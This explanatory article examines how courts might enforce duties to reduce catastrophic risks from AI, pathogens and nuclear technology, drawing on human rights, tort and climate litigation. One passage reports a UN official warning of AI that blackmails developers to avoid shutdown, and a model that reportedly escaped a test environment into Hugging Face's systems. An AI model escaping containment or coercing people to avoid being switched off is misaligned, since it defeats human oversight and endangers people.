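# Judicial enforcement of duties to mitigate catastrophic technological risk

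## What does it mean to enforce a duty against a technological catastrophe in court?

Judicial enforcement of duties to mitigate catastrophic technological risk means using lawsuits to make a government or a company reduce the danger of a technology before it hurts anyone. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction. People have gone to court over such risks from nuclear reactors, physics experiments and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the recent case law concerns climate change, because judges in those cases have already had to decide whether a government is breaking the law today by failing to prevent future harm.

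In *Would it make sense to use human rights law against catastrophic risks*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 December, Ramiro (2022) asked whether the arguments used in climate cases could extend to weapons of mass destruction or to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. That year, the UN Human Rights Council had passed a resolution stating that climate change threatens the right to food, the General Assembly had recognised a right to a healthy environment, and eighteen countries were seeking an advisory opinion on climate duties from the International Court of Justice. Brazil's Supreme Court had ranked the Paris Agreement as a human rights treaty, above ordinary statutes, and had then condemned the federal government for failing to protect the Amazon. Ramiro conceded that the UN resolutions were not enforceable on their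 own, but said they gave lawyers arguments.

In its July 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states have an obligation to prevent significant damage to the environment, according to UNRIC's *Climate*, a United Nations summary. The opinion is not legally binding, as JusticeInfo's *Climate justice* (2025) pointed out, but observers expected it to influence courts around the world.

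The replies on the forum were mostly hostile. One commenter, Tom Henry, worried that if everything becomes a human rights issue, the important rights will lose their force. Another, Sabs, wrote a mock BBC story from March 2029 in which a residents' group objects to a chip factory in Britain. A judge agrees that planning inspectors did not properly consider whether its chips could help to bring about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a technology that some fear could end the human race. The ruling delays the factory by at least five years. Sabs predicted that people would use a right not to die by AGI to block development, and that it would be "relentlessly abused in all sorts of entertaining ways". Sabs also blamed existing rights of environmental review for the cost of American highways and British railways, though the evidence for this is mixed. Ramiro doubted that courts were so powerful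 or so daring. He thought a judge might rule against gain-of-function research, especially after it had caused harm somewhere, but was unlikely to rule against technology in general.

The lawsuit in Sabs's story differs from the one Sabs warns about. The residents in the story complain that an official body skipped a step, and they win a new planning process, not a ban on chips. They never claim a right not to die. How far anyone could abuse such a right depends on who may sue, whom they may sue, and what the judge can order if they win.

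### Four routes

In a rights-based claim, a person or group sues a state for an alleged breach of a constitutional or human right. The right to life is the obvious candidate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses it to argue that states must regulate AI, even though nobody can say how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The claimant must have standing, which means showing a link to the harm before a court will hear the claim. Treaties add further limits. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, but not the protocol that lets individuals complain, so an American who thinks the US government is failing to protect life cannot complain to the UN committee that interprets the covenant, although another state could.

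The remedy a successful claimant gets varies by country. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of the national climate law in 2021. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024) calls this ruling perhaps the most striking example of a court protecting future generations. British judges have much less power over legislation. If they cannot interpret an Act of Parliament as compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, they can only declare it incompatible, and the Act stays in force (Chambers, *Public & Administrative Law & Judicial Review 2026*, 2026).

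In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body's action or inaction was lawful. The defendant is typically a ministry, planning authority or regulator. According to Legal Action Group, a British charity and legal publisher, English judges look for a recognisable legal error rather than asking whether the body made the right choice. Standing is fairly easy to get. Chambers describes a rule of "sufficient interest", under which someone with no private stake may sue over a matter of public importance that nobody else would raise. A claimant who adds a human rights argument must pass a separate "victim" test. Claimants normally have only three months to sue, or six weeks for planning decisions. Judges nearly always work from written evidence, without hearing witnesses, so the process is better suited to arguments about what an agency considered than to arguments about physics.

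In American federal law, section 706 in the U.S. Code requires courts to compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, and to set aside action that is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Judges in both countries often defer, meaning they accept another body's judgment on a question of science or policy.

People usually bring tort claims against whoever creates the danger. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation and sometimes an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. The usual ground is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes people pay for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an American nonprofit, gives blasting with dynamite as the textbook example. It wants courts to also apply strict liability to research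 on potential pandemic pathogens when a laboratory's safety level is too low for the work. A New York trial court, however, dismissed a strict liability claim that people harmed by Covid-19 had brought against the research group EcoHealth Alliance, partly on the ground that laboratory accidents are rare. Claimants can also allege a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety.

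Anyone who wants the activity stopped needs an injunction, and a broad one is hard to get early in a case. In March 2025 a federal court in California denied music publishers a preliminary injunction against the AI company Anthropic because the request was too broad and the publishers had too little proof of irreparable harm (Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, 2026). That was a copyright dispute, but plaintiffs can also seek injunctions under other statutes. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses a California business statute against the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

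An agency can regulate a dangerous activity before anyone has been injured or can show a personal link to the danger, but only within the powers the legislature has given it. It sets conditions, inspects, and penalises those who break the rules. Courts become involved later, if the agency asks a judge to enforce its order or if a company or campaign group challenges the agency's actions through judicial review. LASST found large gaps in the American rules on pathogens as they stood in 2024. The White House policy on enhanced pandemic pathogens covered only federally funded research and relied on an honour system, with no outside inspections. The main federal programme that did reach private laboratories worked from a list of agents that officials update every two years. Most private work on enhanced pathogens was therefore left to tort law.

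In practice, these legal routes overlap. In the Urgenda case, Dutch courts ordered their government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The case was formally a tort claim, but the judges used human rights to work out how much care the state owed. Chatham House, a London policy institute, considers that this decided the result.

Urgenda was also strategic litigation, a lawsuit brought to change policy or conduct beyond the dispute between the parties. Some organisations now specialise in it. Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* introduces LASST as the first nonprofit of its kind. Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* describes suits the group helped launch against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google over psychological and social harm, hoping to set precedents that would govern AI more broadly. The advocates Bliss studied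 have consulted lawyers on whether imposing an existential risk could itself be a tort, a human rights violation or even a crime.

### What the claimant asks for

A court can more easily order a government to stop doing something than to start. The *Introduction* to a Cambridge University Press book on the rights of future generations recounts that the early human rights treaties mostly restrained governments from harming their own citizens. A duty to refrain, such as the duty of police not to shoot demonstrators, is simple to obey. A positive obligation, which requires a state to take steps to protect a right, leaves the state far more choice about how to comply. If a government owes its people protection from an engineered virus, it could ban the research, license it, inspect the laboratories or fund vaccines, and a judge who chooses among these is making a decision that normally belongs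 to a minister.

An association of older Swiss women won KlimaSeniorinnen, a case against Switzerland over its climate policy, at the European Court of Human Rights in 2024. According to Columbia Law School, the court accepted that judges cannot replace legislative or administrative action. But the court added that democracy is more than the will of the majority and has to respect the rule of law.

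A claimant who sues before an accident has to prove a risk from a forecast, whereas after an accident the parties argue about who caused the victims' harm. According to the *Introduction*, a claimant who wants to hold a state responsible for a future threat must usually show that the risk is specifically identifiable, directly linked to the state's actions and imminent. Claimants respond with the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty does not excuse failing to guard against serious or irreversible harm. But some danger remains even after the required precautions are taken. Lawyers call this the residual risk, and people are legally expected to accept it. A court that takes precaution seriously must still decide which risks have to be prevented and which are residual.

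Liability imposed after a catastrophe can also help prevent one if the prospect of paying damages makes a laboratory more careful. This is why LASST cares about strict liability.

Claimants can ask for a better procedure or for a particular outcome. A procedural order sends the decision back to the body that made it, with instructions to assess the risk or consult the residents, and the body may then reach the same decision. The Urgenda order instead required an outcome, a percentage cut in emissions by a set date. Procedural orders look modest, and a judge can make one without settling the science. They can still be very costly to a developer, as in Sabs's story, where the factory is five years late even though the judge forbids nothing.

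It also matters who the defendant is. Human rights treaties primarily bind states, but companies own much of the technology that people fear. Someone who is afraid of a private laboratory can sue it in tort, or can sue the state for failing to control it, which requires proving something about both the laboratory and the state. In England, however, a private body that performs a public function can face judicial review, because courts look at the nature of a decision rather than the status of whoever made it. A proposal on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, would go further and require producers of autonomous AI systems to prevent violations of certain human rights, with liability if they fail. The rationale is that future AI may cause harms that no specific law anticipates.

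### Why catastrophic risk is hard for judges

In the 2022 thread, Ramiro asked Tom Henry why running a risk of global catastrophe shouldn't count as a human rights violation if failing to deter torture can. The size of the harm can hardly explain the difference. Probability partly does, but courts also have trouble with these risks because the worst catastrophes have never happened, and if one did, there might be nobody left to compensate.

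After an explosion, experts can examine the wreckage and tell a judge what went wrong, but no such evidence exists for human extinction. As Bliss observes, we by definition have no experience of events that end humanity, and we cannot find the right response by trial and error. Smaller accidents provide some evidence (a laboratory leak is evidence about leaks), but they do not settle whether an accident could end humanity. A court depends on theory, and on the few people who understand it, to answer that question.

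*Safeguarding the Far Future* (Arvidsson, 2023) examines this problem in the dispute over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that critics feared could create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A court in such a case may have to assess science that only a small community of experts can follow, and would then probably have to rely on the scientists whose work it had been asked to restrain.

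Estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ widely. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, while William MacAskill, also an Oxford philosopher, suggested less than one in a hundred. Bliss cites both and warns that such estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. A judge therefore has no agreed number to use when weighing the danger against the harm of stopping a project. Arvidsson worries that the judge may feel compelled to dismiss the claim as speculative. Druzin and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle, since experts generally agree that the risk from AI is above zero. That seems insufficient, because the same is true of a great many things. The principle needs a threshold, and a judge who sets one is again making policy.

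Tort law encourages care by threatening to make people pay for the harm they cause. That threat has no force if the disaster would kill the claimant, the defendant and the judge, and it weakens well before disasters reach that scale. A laboratory that started a pandemic could pay no more than its assets and insurance, so once the damage exceeded that sum, a million further deaths would not increase what it paid. To be useful against harm this large, a court order has to come before the harm occurs, when the claimant has the least evidence.

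Many of those with the most to lose cannot sue because they do not exist yet. According to the *Introduction*, nobody can bring a case at the international level on behalf of future generations, even with strong evidence that a state's actions will harm them. Bliss found advocates considering remedies such as persuading judges to recognise future people as legal persons, with standing or a right to life of their own.

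## Do human rights oblige states to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened?

Human rights treaties oblige states to prevent some deaths, including those caused by accidents and private criminals. The European Court of Human Rights derived this positive obligation from Article 2 of the European Convention, which protects the right to life. But it did so in cases about particular people in a particular place, which are very different from a disaster that could kill everyone and has never happened.

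### What the authorities must have known

The basic test comes from Osman v United Kingdom (1998). The Strasbourg court held that a state breaches the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person from someone else's criminal acts, and failed to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The case arose in London, where a teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The school raised its worries with the police in spring 1987, someone then repeatedly vandalised the Osmans' home, and in March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet and killed his father.

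The British government wanted a stricter test, under which only something like gross negligence would breach the duty. The judges rejected that, but added that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, who have to set priorities and cannot predict what people will do. The court ruled against the Osmans, finding no point at which the police should have realised that the family's lives were in danger, partly because a psychiatrist had examined Paget-Lewis three times and found no mental illness.

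Taken literally, the Osman test would defeat almost any claim about a dangerous technology, because the claimant would have to name the victims and show that the danger was immediate. Öneryıldız v Turkey (2004) relaxed both requirements. People had built a slum beside a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul, and in May 1991 experts reported that the tip had no means of preventing a methane explosion. The tip exploded almost two years later, killing nine of Mr Öneryıldız's relatives. The court found that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to people living near the tip, without asking which of them were in danger. It also thought the risk had existed long before the experts wrote their report. "Immediate" here means something closer to "already present" than "about to happen", which helps claims about reactors or laboratories.

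Turkey could also have avoided the disaster cheaply by installing a gas-extraction system, which its own regulations required. Istanbul's city council had opposed an official recommendation to bring the tip up to standard, and then opposed a district mayor's attempt to have it closed.

In Budayeva v Russia (2008), the court extended the duty to natural hazards. Mudslides hit the town of Tyrnauz in July 2000, after the regional government had received four warnings in eleven months about a damaged dam and missing observation posts. It had apparently set aside no money for either. The court also said that when an activity is itself dangerous, the state must have rules suited to that activity, covering its licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision. The state must also have procedures for finding faults and must inform the public. Governments have more latitude over natural hazards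 than over man-made dangers, but in both cases they choose how to meet the duty.

The list could easily apply to a virology laboratory or an AI company. Matching the facts of the earlier cases would be harder, because experts had told officials in Istanbul and Tyrnauz what was likely to go wrong and what to do about it.

### When the science is uncertain

In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights considered a danger that was much harder to define precisely. For decades, criminal gangs, businesses and residents had dumped, buried and burned waste across part of Campania that Italians call the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires. About 2.9 million people live there. In 1996, a parliamentary inquiry reported the illegal dumping and rising cancer rates. The US Navy took precautions for its own personnel in the area in 2011, and Italy passed a law to map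 the contaminated farmland two years later.

Italy's lawyers did not seem to dispute that dioxins and heavy metals endanger life, but they argued that nobody had proved that the pollution had caused any particular applicant's illness. The court held that the applicants did not have to prove this. It defined a "real" risk as one that is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and an "imminent" risk as one that is close in space and time. The applicants met this standard because they had lived for years in municipalities that the government had listed as polluted, and the pollution had never stopped.

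The judges then took what they called a precautionary approach. The duty applied even when the exact effects on a person's health were uncertain, because much of the duty was to find out what those effects were. Otherwise a state could escape its obligation by failing to investigate. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes this as a change in the point at which causation is assessed. The government wanted proof after the event that the applicants would not have fallen ill without the pollution, which is almost impossible for diseases with many causes. The court asked whether the evidence had been clear enough beforehand for the authorities to know of the risk. According to ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025), this was the first time the court had found a violation of the right to life over large-scale pollution.

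The point about investigation applies well to other technologies. A government that refused to test frontier AI models, or to inspect laboratories working on enhanced pathogens, could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody knows how dangerous they are. The rest of the judgment is less helpful, because scientists already knew that the pollutants in Campania could cause cancer, and health authorities had recorded rising cancer rates. The doubt was about who had been harmed and how badly, whereas experts disagree about whether these technologies could cause human extinction at all.

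Italy had failed to respond in a systematic, coordinated way, and the court gave it two years from the date the judgment became final to produce a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform. The order was demanding but left the choice of clean-up methods to the government. The court also refused to let the environmental associations sue on behalf of their members. It had allowed this in KlimaSeniorinnen, but said that rule applied only to climate change. A nonprofit worried about AI would therefore probably have to find individual applicants.

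### General Comment 36

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, takes a broader view than the European Court of Human Rights. Its guide to the right to life, General Comment 36, was published in 2019. The central phrase, quoted by Druzin and colleagues, requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations that can result in loss of life", so a state can be in breach even if nobody dies. A general comment does not bind states as the treaty does, but lawyers treat it as the leading interpretation.

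This wording includes neither an identified victim nor an immediate danger. The Committee's examples of threats include industrial accidents, pollution and life-threatening disease, and it expects states to supervise private bodies whose activities could kill people. On environmental damage and climate change, it explicitly endorsed a precautionary approach and referred to future generations' right to life.

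The Committee also wrote that using or threatening to use weapons of mass destruction is incompatible with respect for the right to life. It said that states must stop such weapons from spreading, keep them away from non-state groups, refrain from developing or testing them, destroy existing stockpiles and guard against accidental use. States must do all of this "in accordance with their international obligations", so a nuclear-armed state can reply that it has never accepted a deadline for disarmament.

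This duty is the closest human rights law comes to a rule about catastrophic risk as such. The Committee singled out weapons of mass destruction because they kill on a catastrophic scale, and it asked for precautions against accidents as well as deliberate use. A state that let a terrorist group build a biological weapon would plainly breach this duty. A commercial AI model is not a weapon of mass destruction, however, so a claimant would need some further argument, perhaps that the model helps people make one. The Committee came closer to AI when it said that states should not develop autonomous weapons or put them into operation without first establishing that their use would respect the right to life.

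### The argument for a duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, so it covers any grave and uncertain danger, not only environmental ones. They also argue that the right to life now includes precaution. If both claims are true, states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The argument that states must prevent such a catastrophe relies on the right to life partly for a practical reason. It would be hard to find an international tribunal with the power to hear a claim based on precaution alone, whereas human rights treaties come with courts and monitoring bodies. Because those treaties bind states rather than companies, the claim has to be that a state failed to control its companies. A threat can trigger the duty to protect life even if no human is behind it, as with the mudslides in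 Tyrnauz, so an AI system that had escaped human control would also trigger it. A state can also be responsible for harm to people abroad if the danger starts on its own territory.

#### Is precaution a rule of international law?

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which applies it to "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Treaties on climate, biodiversity and the oceans use similar language. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. The EU's General Court has gone further and treats precaution as a general principle of EU law that also covers health and safety.

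However, an appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said in 1998 that the principle still lacked an authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel said in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who supports a strong duty of precaution, wrote in 2007 that under general international law the principle applied only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite all three, but only in footnotes. Their claim looks reasonable for pollution and climate, but for technology in general it is closer to a proposal about what the law should become.

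It is also disputed whether the precautionary principle requires states to act or only permits them to. The Seabed Disputes Chamber treated it as a requirement in 2011, when it held that a state fails to exercise due diligence over seabed mining if it ignores plausible indications of risk. If the principle only permits action, a government that restricted AI models could still rely on it against a trading partner's complaint. The WTO's Appellate Body has accepted that a government may follow a minority of qualified scientists when it sets health policy. But on this reading, nobody could use the principle to force a reluctant government to regulate.

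The argument may work without its first premise, that precaution binds every state on every subject. Human rights bodies have already read precaution into the rights they enforce, as in Cannavacciuolo and General Comment 36, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has done the same for the right to life. A lawyer could start from those sources instead, but they all concern the environment or public health, so the lawyer would still have to persuade a court that AI is similar enough.

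#### Is an AI catastrophe foreseeable?

Governments have received warnings and have issued some themselves. In 2023 the White House's strategic plan for AI research referred to "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". That September the UK's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A claimant would use statements like these to show what the state knew, as the applicants in Cannavacciuolo used Italy's parliamentary inquiries.

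In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, launched a call at the UN General Assembly for binding limits on AI by the end of 2026. On 7 September 2026, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that he called for international red lines, "cast-iron guarantees" on safety and independent verification in place of companies' own reports. He said that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. Two months before his address, OpenAI had confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

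The Human Rights Council cannot bind states, and a speech by the High Commissioner creates no legal duty. But a warning in such a speech is evidence that makes it harder for a government to claim later that it could not have known of the risk. The escape in July matters more because it shows that one step in the feared chain of events can happen, although the step from there to mass death remains theoretical.

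Knowing that serious people are worried about a threat is not quite the same as foreseeing it. Druzin and colleagues rely on Daniel Billy v Australia, a climate complaint from the Torres Strait Islands, where the Human Rights Committee considered a danger to life ten to fifteen years away. But the islanders, who won on other grounds, lost on the right to life because the Committee thought this period left Australia time to protect them. A claimant who says that AI will become catastrophic in fifteen years can expect the same answer, and one who avoids it by saying two years has to defend a much bolder forecast.

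#### What would count as compliance?

Druzin and colleagues take their list of state duties from Budayeva. A state must keep assessing the risk and must pass laws on licensing, operation and supervision that bind both public and private developers. If an AI system kills people in an attack that humanity survives, the state must also investigate and prosecute those responsible. Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave the detailed form of regulation to others.

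Druzin and colleagues argue at one point that governments should not authorise AI products until the potential harms, including any existential threat, are fully understood. No developer could meet that condition today, so in practice it would halt the release of new AI products. The proposal depends on reversing the burden of proof, so that developers must show their products are safe. There is a sensible reason for this, since developers hold most of the relevant information. But Druzin and colleagues concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

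Critics object that the benefits of AI are certain while the catastrophe is speculative. The law professor John McGinnis argues for this reason that regulation aimed at existential risk should wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration means achieving a given level of safety at the lowest cost, and does not require the benefits of safety to exceed its costs. They also cite Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This defends regulation in principle, but a judge could not use it to determine how large the margin should be.

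The European cases suggest that a state's minimum duty is fairly modest. A state with a law like the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses and requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems, would have a decent defence, even though the Act does not directly address extinction. The state most exposed to a claim would be one that had received repeated expert warnings but had no testing programme, no supervision of developers and no plan. A court could order that state to start assessing the risk without itself deciding how likely extinction is. Ordering it to ban frontier AI would override the latitude that Strasbourg gives governments in all these cases.

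### Claims that failed before the duty was reached

Claims about remote technological dangers have mostly failed at an early stage. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v Switzerland* (1997), residents near the Mühleberg nuclear power station had objected to the renewal of its licence. The Swiss government rejected their objections, and no court could review the decision. The residents complained under Article 6 of the European Convention, which gives people access to a court when their civil rights are at stake. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they were victims but held that Article 6 did not apply. They had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a serious, specific and imminent danger, so the link between the licence and their physical safety was "too tenuous and remote".

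This reasoning is rather circular. The residents could not contest the plant's safety in court because they had not already proved that it was unsafe. Dissenting in *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland*, joined by six other judges, Judge Pettiti asked whether local people had to be irradiated before they could seek a remedy.

The court nevertheless took the same approach in *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), about the Beznau plant. According to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law, the applicants again failed to show a specific and imminent danger to themselves. Swissinfo reported that the court also considered the use of nuclear power a policy decision. Both judgments were about access to a court, and neither decided whether Switzerland had done enough to protect its residents' lives.

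The two nuclear weapons complaints failed at a different stage, because the UN Human Rights Committee did not accept that the complainants were victims. In E.W. v Netherlands (1993), thousands of Dutch residents challenged preparations to station nuclear-armed cruise missiles in their country. The Committee held that the preparations had not put the residents in imminent danger of death. It added that the complaints procedure was not designed for public debate about disarmament.

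In Bordes and Temeharo v France (1996), residents of Tahiti argued that French underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific could fracture the atolls and cause a catastrophic accident. The UN Human Rights Committee said this risk was highly controversial even among scientists, and that it could not establish who was right. It dismissed the complaint but repeated its view that nuclear weapons are among the greatest threats to the right to life.

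That case is probably the best guide to how the Committee would treat a complaint about AI today. Its members could believe that the technology threatens humanity and still find that the complainant is not a victim. Cannavacciuolo relaxes the European rule on imminence, but only for people living in an area the state itself has identified as dangerous. A resident of Lyon who fears extinction from a model trained in California is no more exposed to that danger than anyone else on Earth.

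So a state may owe a duty that no individual can enforce. The Committee can still ask about the duty when it reviews the state's periodic reports, which doesn't require a victim, but it can then only make recommendations.

### The American exception

Many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, where the constitutional argument is much weaker. In DeShaney v Winnebago County (1989), the Supreme Court heard the case of Joshua DeShaney, a four-year-old in Wisconsin whose father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had received reports of abuse for more than a year but left him in the home. He would have had a strong case under the "knew or ought to have known" test.

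They lost by six votes to three. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive anyone of life or liberty without due process of law, and the majority read this as a limit on what the state may do to people, not a duty to protect them from one another. The main exception is for people whose liberty the state has taken away, such as prisoners. Many lower courts have added another for dangers that officials create. That exception might matter if a federal laboratory were the source of the risk, but it would not help much against a government that had merely failed to regulate a private company.

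The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not fill the gap, because the United States ratified it on the understanding that its main provisions would not be enforceable in American courts without further legislation. American governments have also disputed the Human Rights Committee's view that the treaty protects people in other countries. An American who wants a judge to restrain an AI developer therefore gets little help from the right to life and has to rely on statutes or tort law.

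## What has climate litigation shown about court-ordered risk reduction?

Climate change is the only global danger that courts have repeatedly ordered governments to do more about before the worst of the harm arrives. *Human Rights*, a chapter on this litigation by Wewerinke-Singh and Maxwell, reports that people had brought more than a hundred rights-based climate cases by the end of 2022, mostly in national courts and against states. Most of the decided cases were about a country's overall effort to cut emissions, rather than a single mine or power station. Someone suing to make a government reduce the risk from AI or engineered pathogens would probably also be asking for a better national policy on a danger that many people help to create.

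### How judges got from a right to an order

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, won at all three levels of the Dutch courts between 2015 and 2019. The Supreme Court held that the rights to life and to private and family life, in Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, oblige the Netherlands to do its part against dangerous climate change. The judges based the required emissions cut on a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, which estimated that developed countries would have to cut emissions by 25 to 40% from 1990 levels by 2020 to keep warming to about 2°C. The Dutch government had accepted that range and planned for a 30% cut until 2011, when it lowered its target without giving a scientific reason. The court ordered a 25% cut, the bottom of the range, and left the choice of measures to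 politicians.

The judges held the state to the least demanding figure in a consensus that the state itself had endorsed, so the ruling was more modest than it looks. The government also argued that the Netherlands emits too little for a deeper cut to matter. The court replied that almost any country could say the same, so each is responsible for its own share.

In March 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in Neubauer v Germany that the country's climate act threatened the future freedom of the young people who had brought the case. It found no breach of the state's duty to protect their life and health, because legislators have wide latitude over how to do that. The act required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 and set no targets after that. An expert council had estimated that Germany could emit about 6.7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, and the judges calculated that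 the act would leave less than a billion of those tonnes for the years after 2030. Since nearly everything people do still causes emissions, a later government would have to restrict people's freedom drastically. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set targets for the years after 2030.

In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights had to decide who could complain about a danger that affects everyone. An association of older women had sued alongside four individual women, who described how heatwaves harmed their health. The court held that none of the four was a victim, because an individual must show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for protection. The association could sue because it existed to defend people against those effects and genuinely represented them. Its members did not have to qualify as victims themselves.

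The association then won under Article 8. As EJIL: Talk!'s *Watch this space take 2* explains, the court held that Switzerland needed new legislation with concrete targets, and that the legislation should quantify "a carbon budget, or otherwise national greenhouse gas limitations". The court did not set the figure itself. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*, the only sum it ordered Switzerland to pay was €80,000 in costs and expenses.

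In Held v Montana, sixteen young people relied on a more specific text, the state constitution's guarantee of a "clean and healthful environment". They challenged a statute that forbade state agencies to consider greenhouse gases when reviewing projects such as coal mines. A trial judge struck down the statute in 2023, and the Montana Supreme Court agreed in December 2024. Montana argued, as the Netherlands had, that its emissions were too small to matter, and it also lost. The ruling allows officials to consider emissions again but does not require anyone to reduce them.

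### Where judges refused

Juliana v United States began in 2015, when 21 young Americans claimed a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that climate change had injured some of them and that federal policy had plausibly contributed. It still dismissed the case by two votes to one. The claimants wanted the government to draw up a plan to reduce emissions under a judge's supervision, and the majority thought only Congress and the president could make such a plan. The dissenting judge, Josephine Staton, compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences as an asteroid approaches.

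The majority did not dispute that the danger was grave, but they doubted that a court had the power to deal with it. That doubt would apply equally to a graver danger. The case never reached trial. Jaffe (2025), an environmental lawyer, reports that in 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered its dismissal for the second time.

The 22 young claimants in Lighthiser v Trump tried to avoid this problem by asking for less. They challenged three executive orders that promote fossil fuels, and wanted an injunction to stop agencies from carrying them out. According to Climate Case Chart's *Lighthiser v. Trump*, the trial judge found that their harm was traceable to the orders, but thought that Juliana prevented him from granting a remedy. In the Ninth Circuit's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), the appeal judges called even the link between the orders and the harm too speculative, because agencies might do the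 same things under other laws.

They also thought the injunction would be unmanageable. A judge would have to examine every federal energy decision and work out whether officials were secretly relying on the banned orders. The claimants wanted to reverse staff cuts, cancelled research grants and changes to the wording of government websites. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that Congress has set up procedures for challenging agency actions one at a time, while this lawsuit challenged hundreds at once. The decision is not binding precedent, but Public Justice (2026), which sides with the claimants, announced that the full court declined in August 2026 to rehear the case.

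Challenging a more specific policy does not guarantee success. In April 2026 another group of young people lost a challenge to the way the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) values future harm when it proposes major regulations. Bloomberg Law's *Youth Lose Appeal Over EPA's Emissions 'Discounting' Rule* (2026) reported that they had failed to establish an injury, a link between that injury and the agency, or a remedy that would help. *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA* (Drugmand, 2026) reported that in November, 21 young petitioners challenged the EPA's repeal of a rule on carbon pollution from power plants. Their case at least gives the judges a single decision to review, as the Supreme Court had in Massachusetts v EPA (2007).

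Dutch judges have ordered their government to cut emissions by a set percentage, but they have struggled to do the same to a company. In 2021, in a case brought by Milieudefensie, the Dutch arm of Friends of the Earth, a district court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The order covered emissions from customers burning Shell's fuels, about 90% of the total. An appeal court overturned it in 2024. The appeal judges agreed that Shell was obliged to reduce its emissions but could not determine a precise percentage (Insurance Journal, *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions*, 2026).

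The IPCC range in Urgenda applied to developed countries as a group, so the Dutch court could apply the lowest figure in that range to the Netherlands. The appeal judges in the Shell case had only global averages and widely varying estimates for the oil and gas industry. They also thought that if Shell sold less fuel, its competitors might sell more. Milieudefensie objects, persuasively, that an obligation without a target hardly binds the company. Milieudefensie (2026) reports that the Dutch Supreme Court heard its appeal on 22 May 2026. Chambers and Partners' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) puts the expected judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

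In June 2026, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions its customers produce (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). A judge can thus require a company to examine a danger without first calculating how much of it the company must remove.

### The advisory opinions of 2025

Much of the argument in these cases is about how hard a state has to try. In its July 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice applied a standard of due diligence, which measures a state's efforts and does not require it to guarantee a result. Avila, Campos and colleagues, lawyers and campaigners who support climate cases, have collected the important passages for use in litigation. The court called the standard "stringent" and said that each party to the Paris Agreement must do its utmost to set targets that reflect its highest possible ambition.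 States must then do more than adopt a policy as a formality; they must take measures reasonably capable of meeting those targets, including measures to control private companies.

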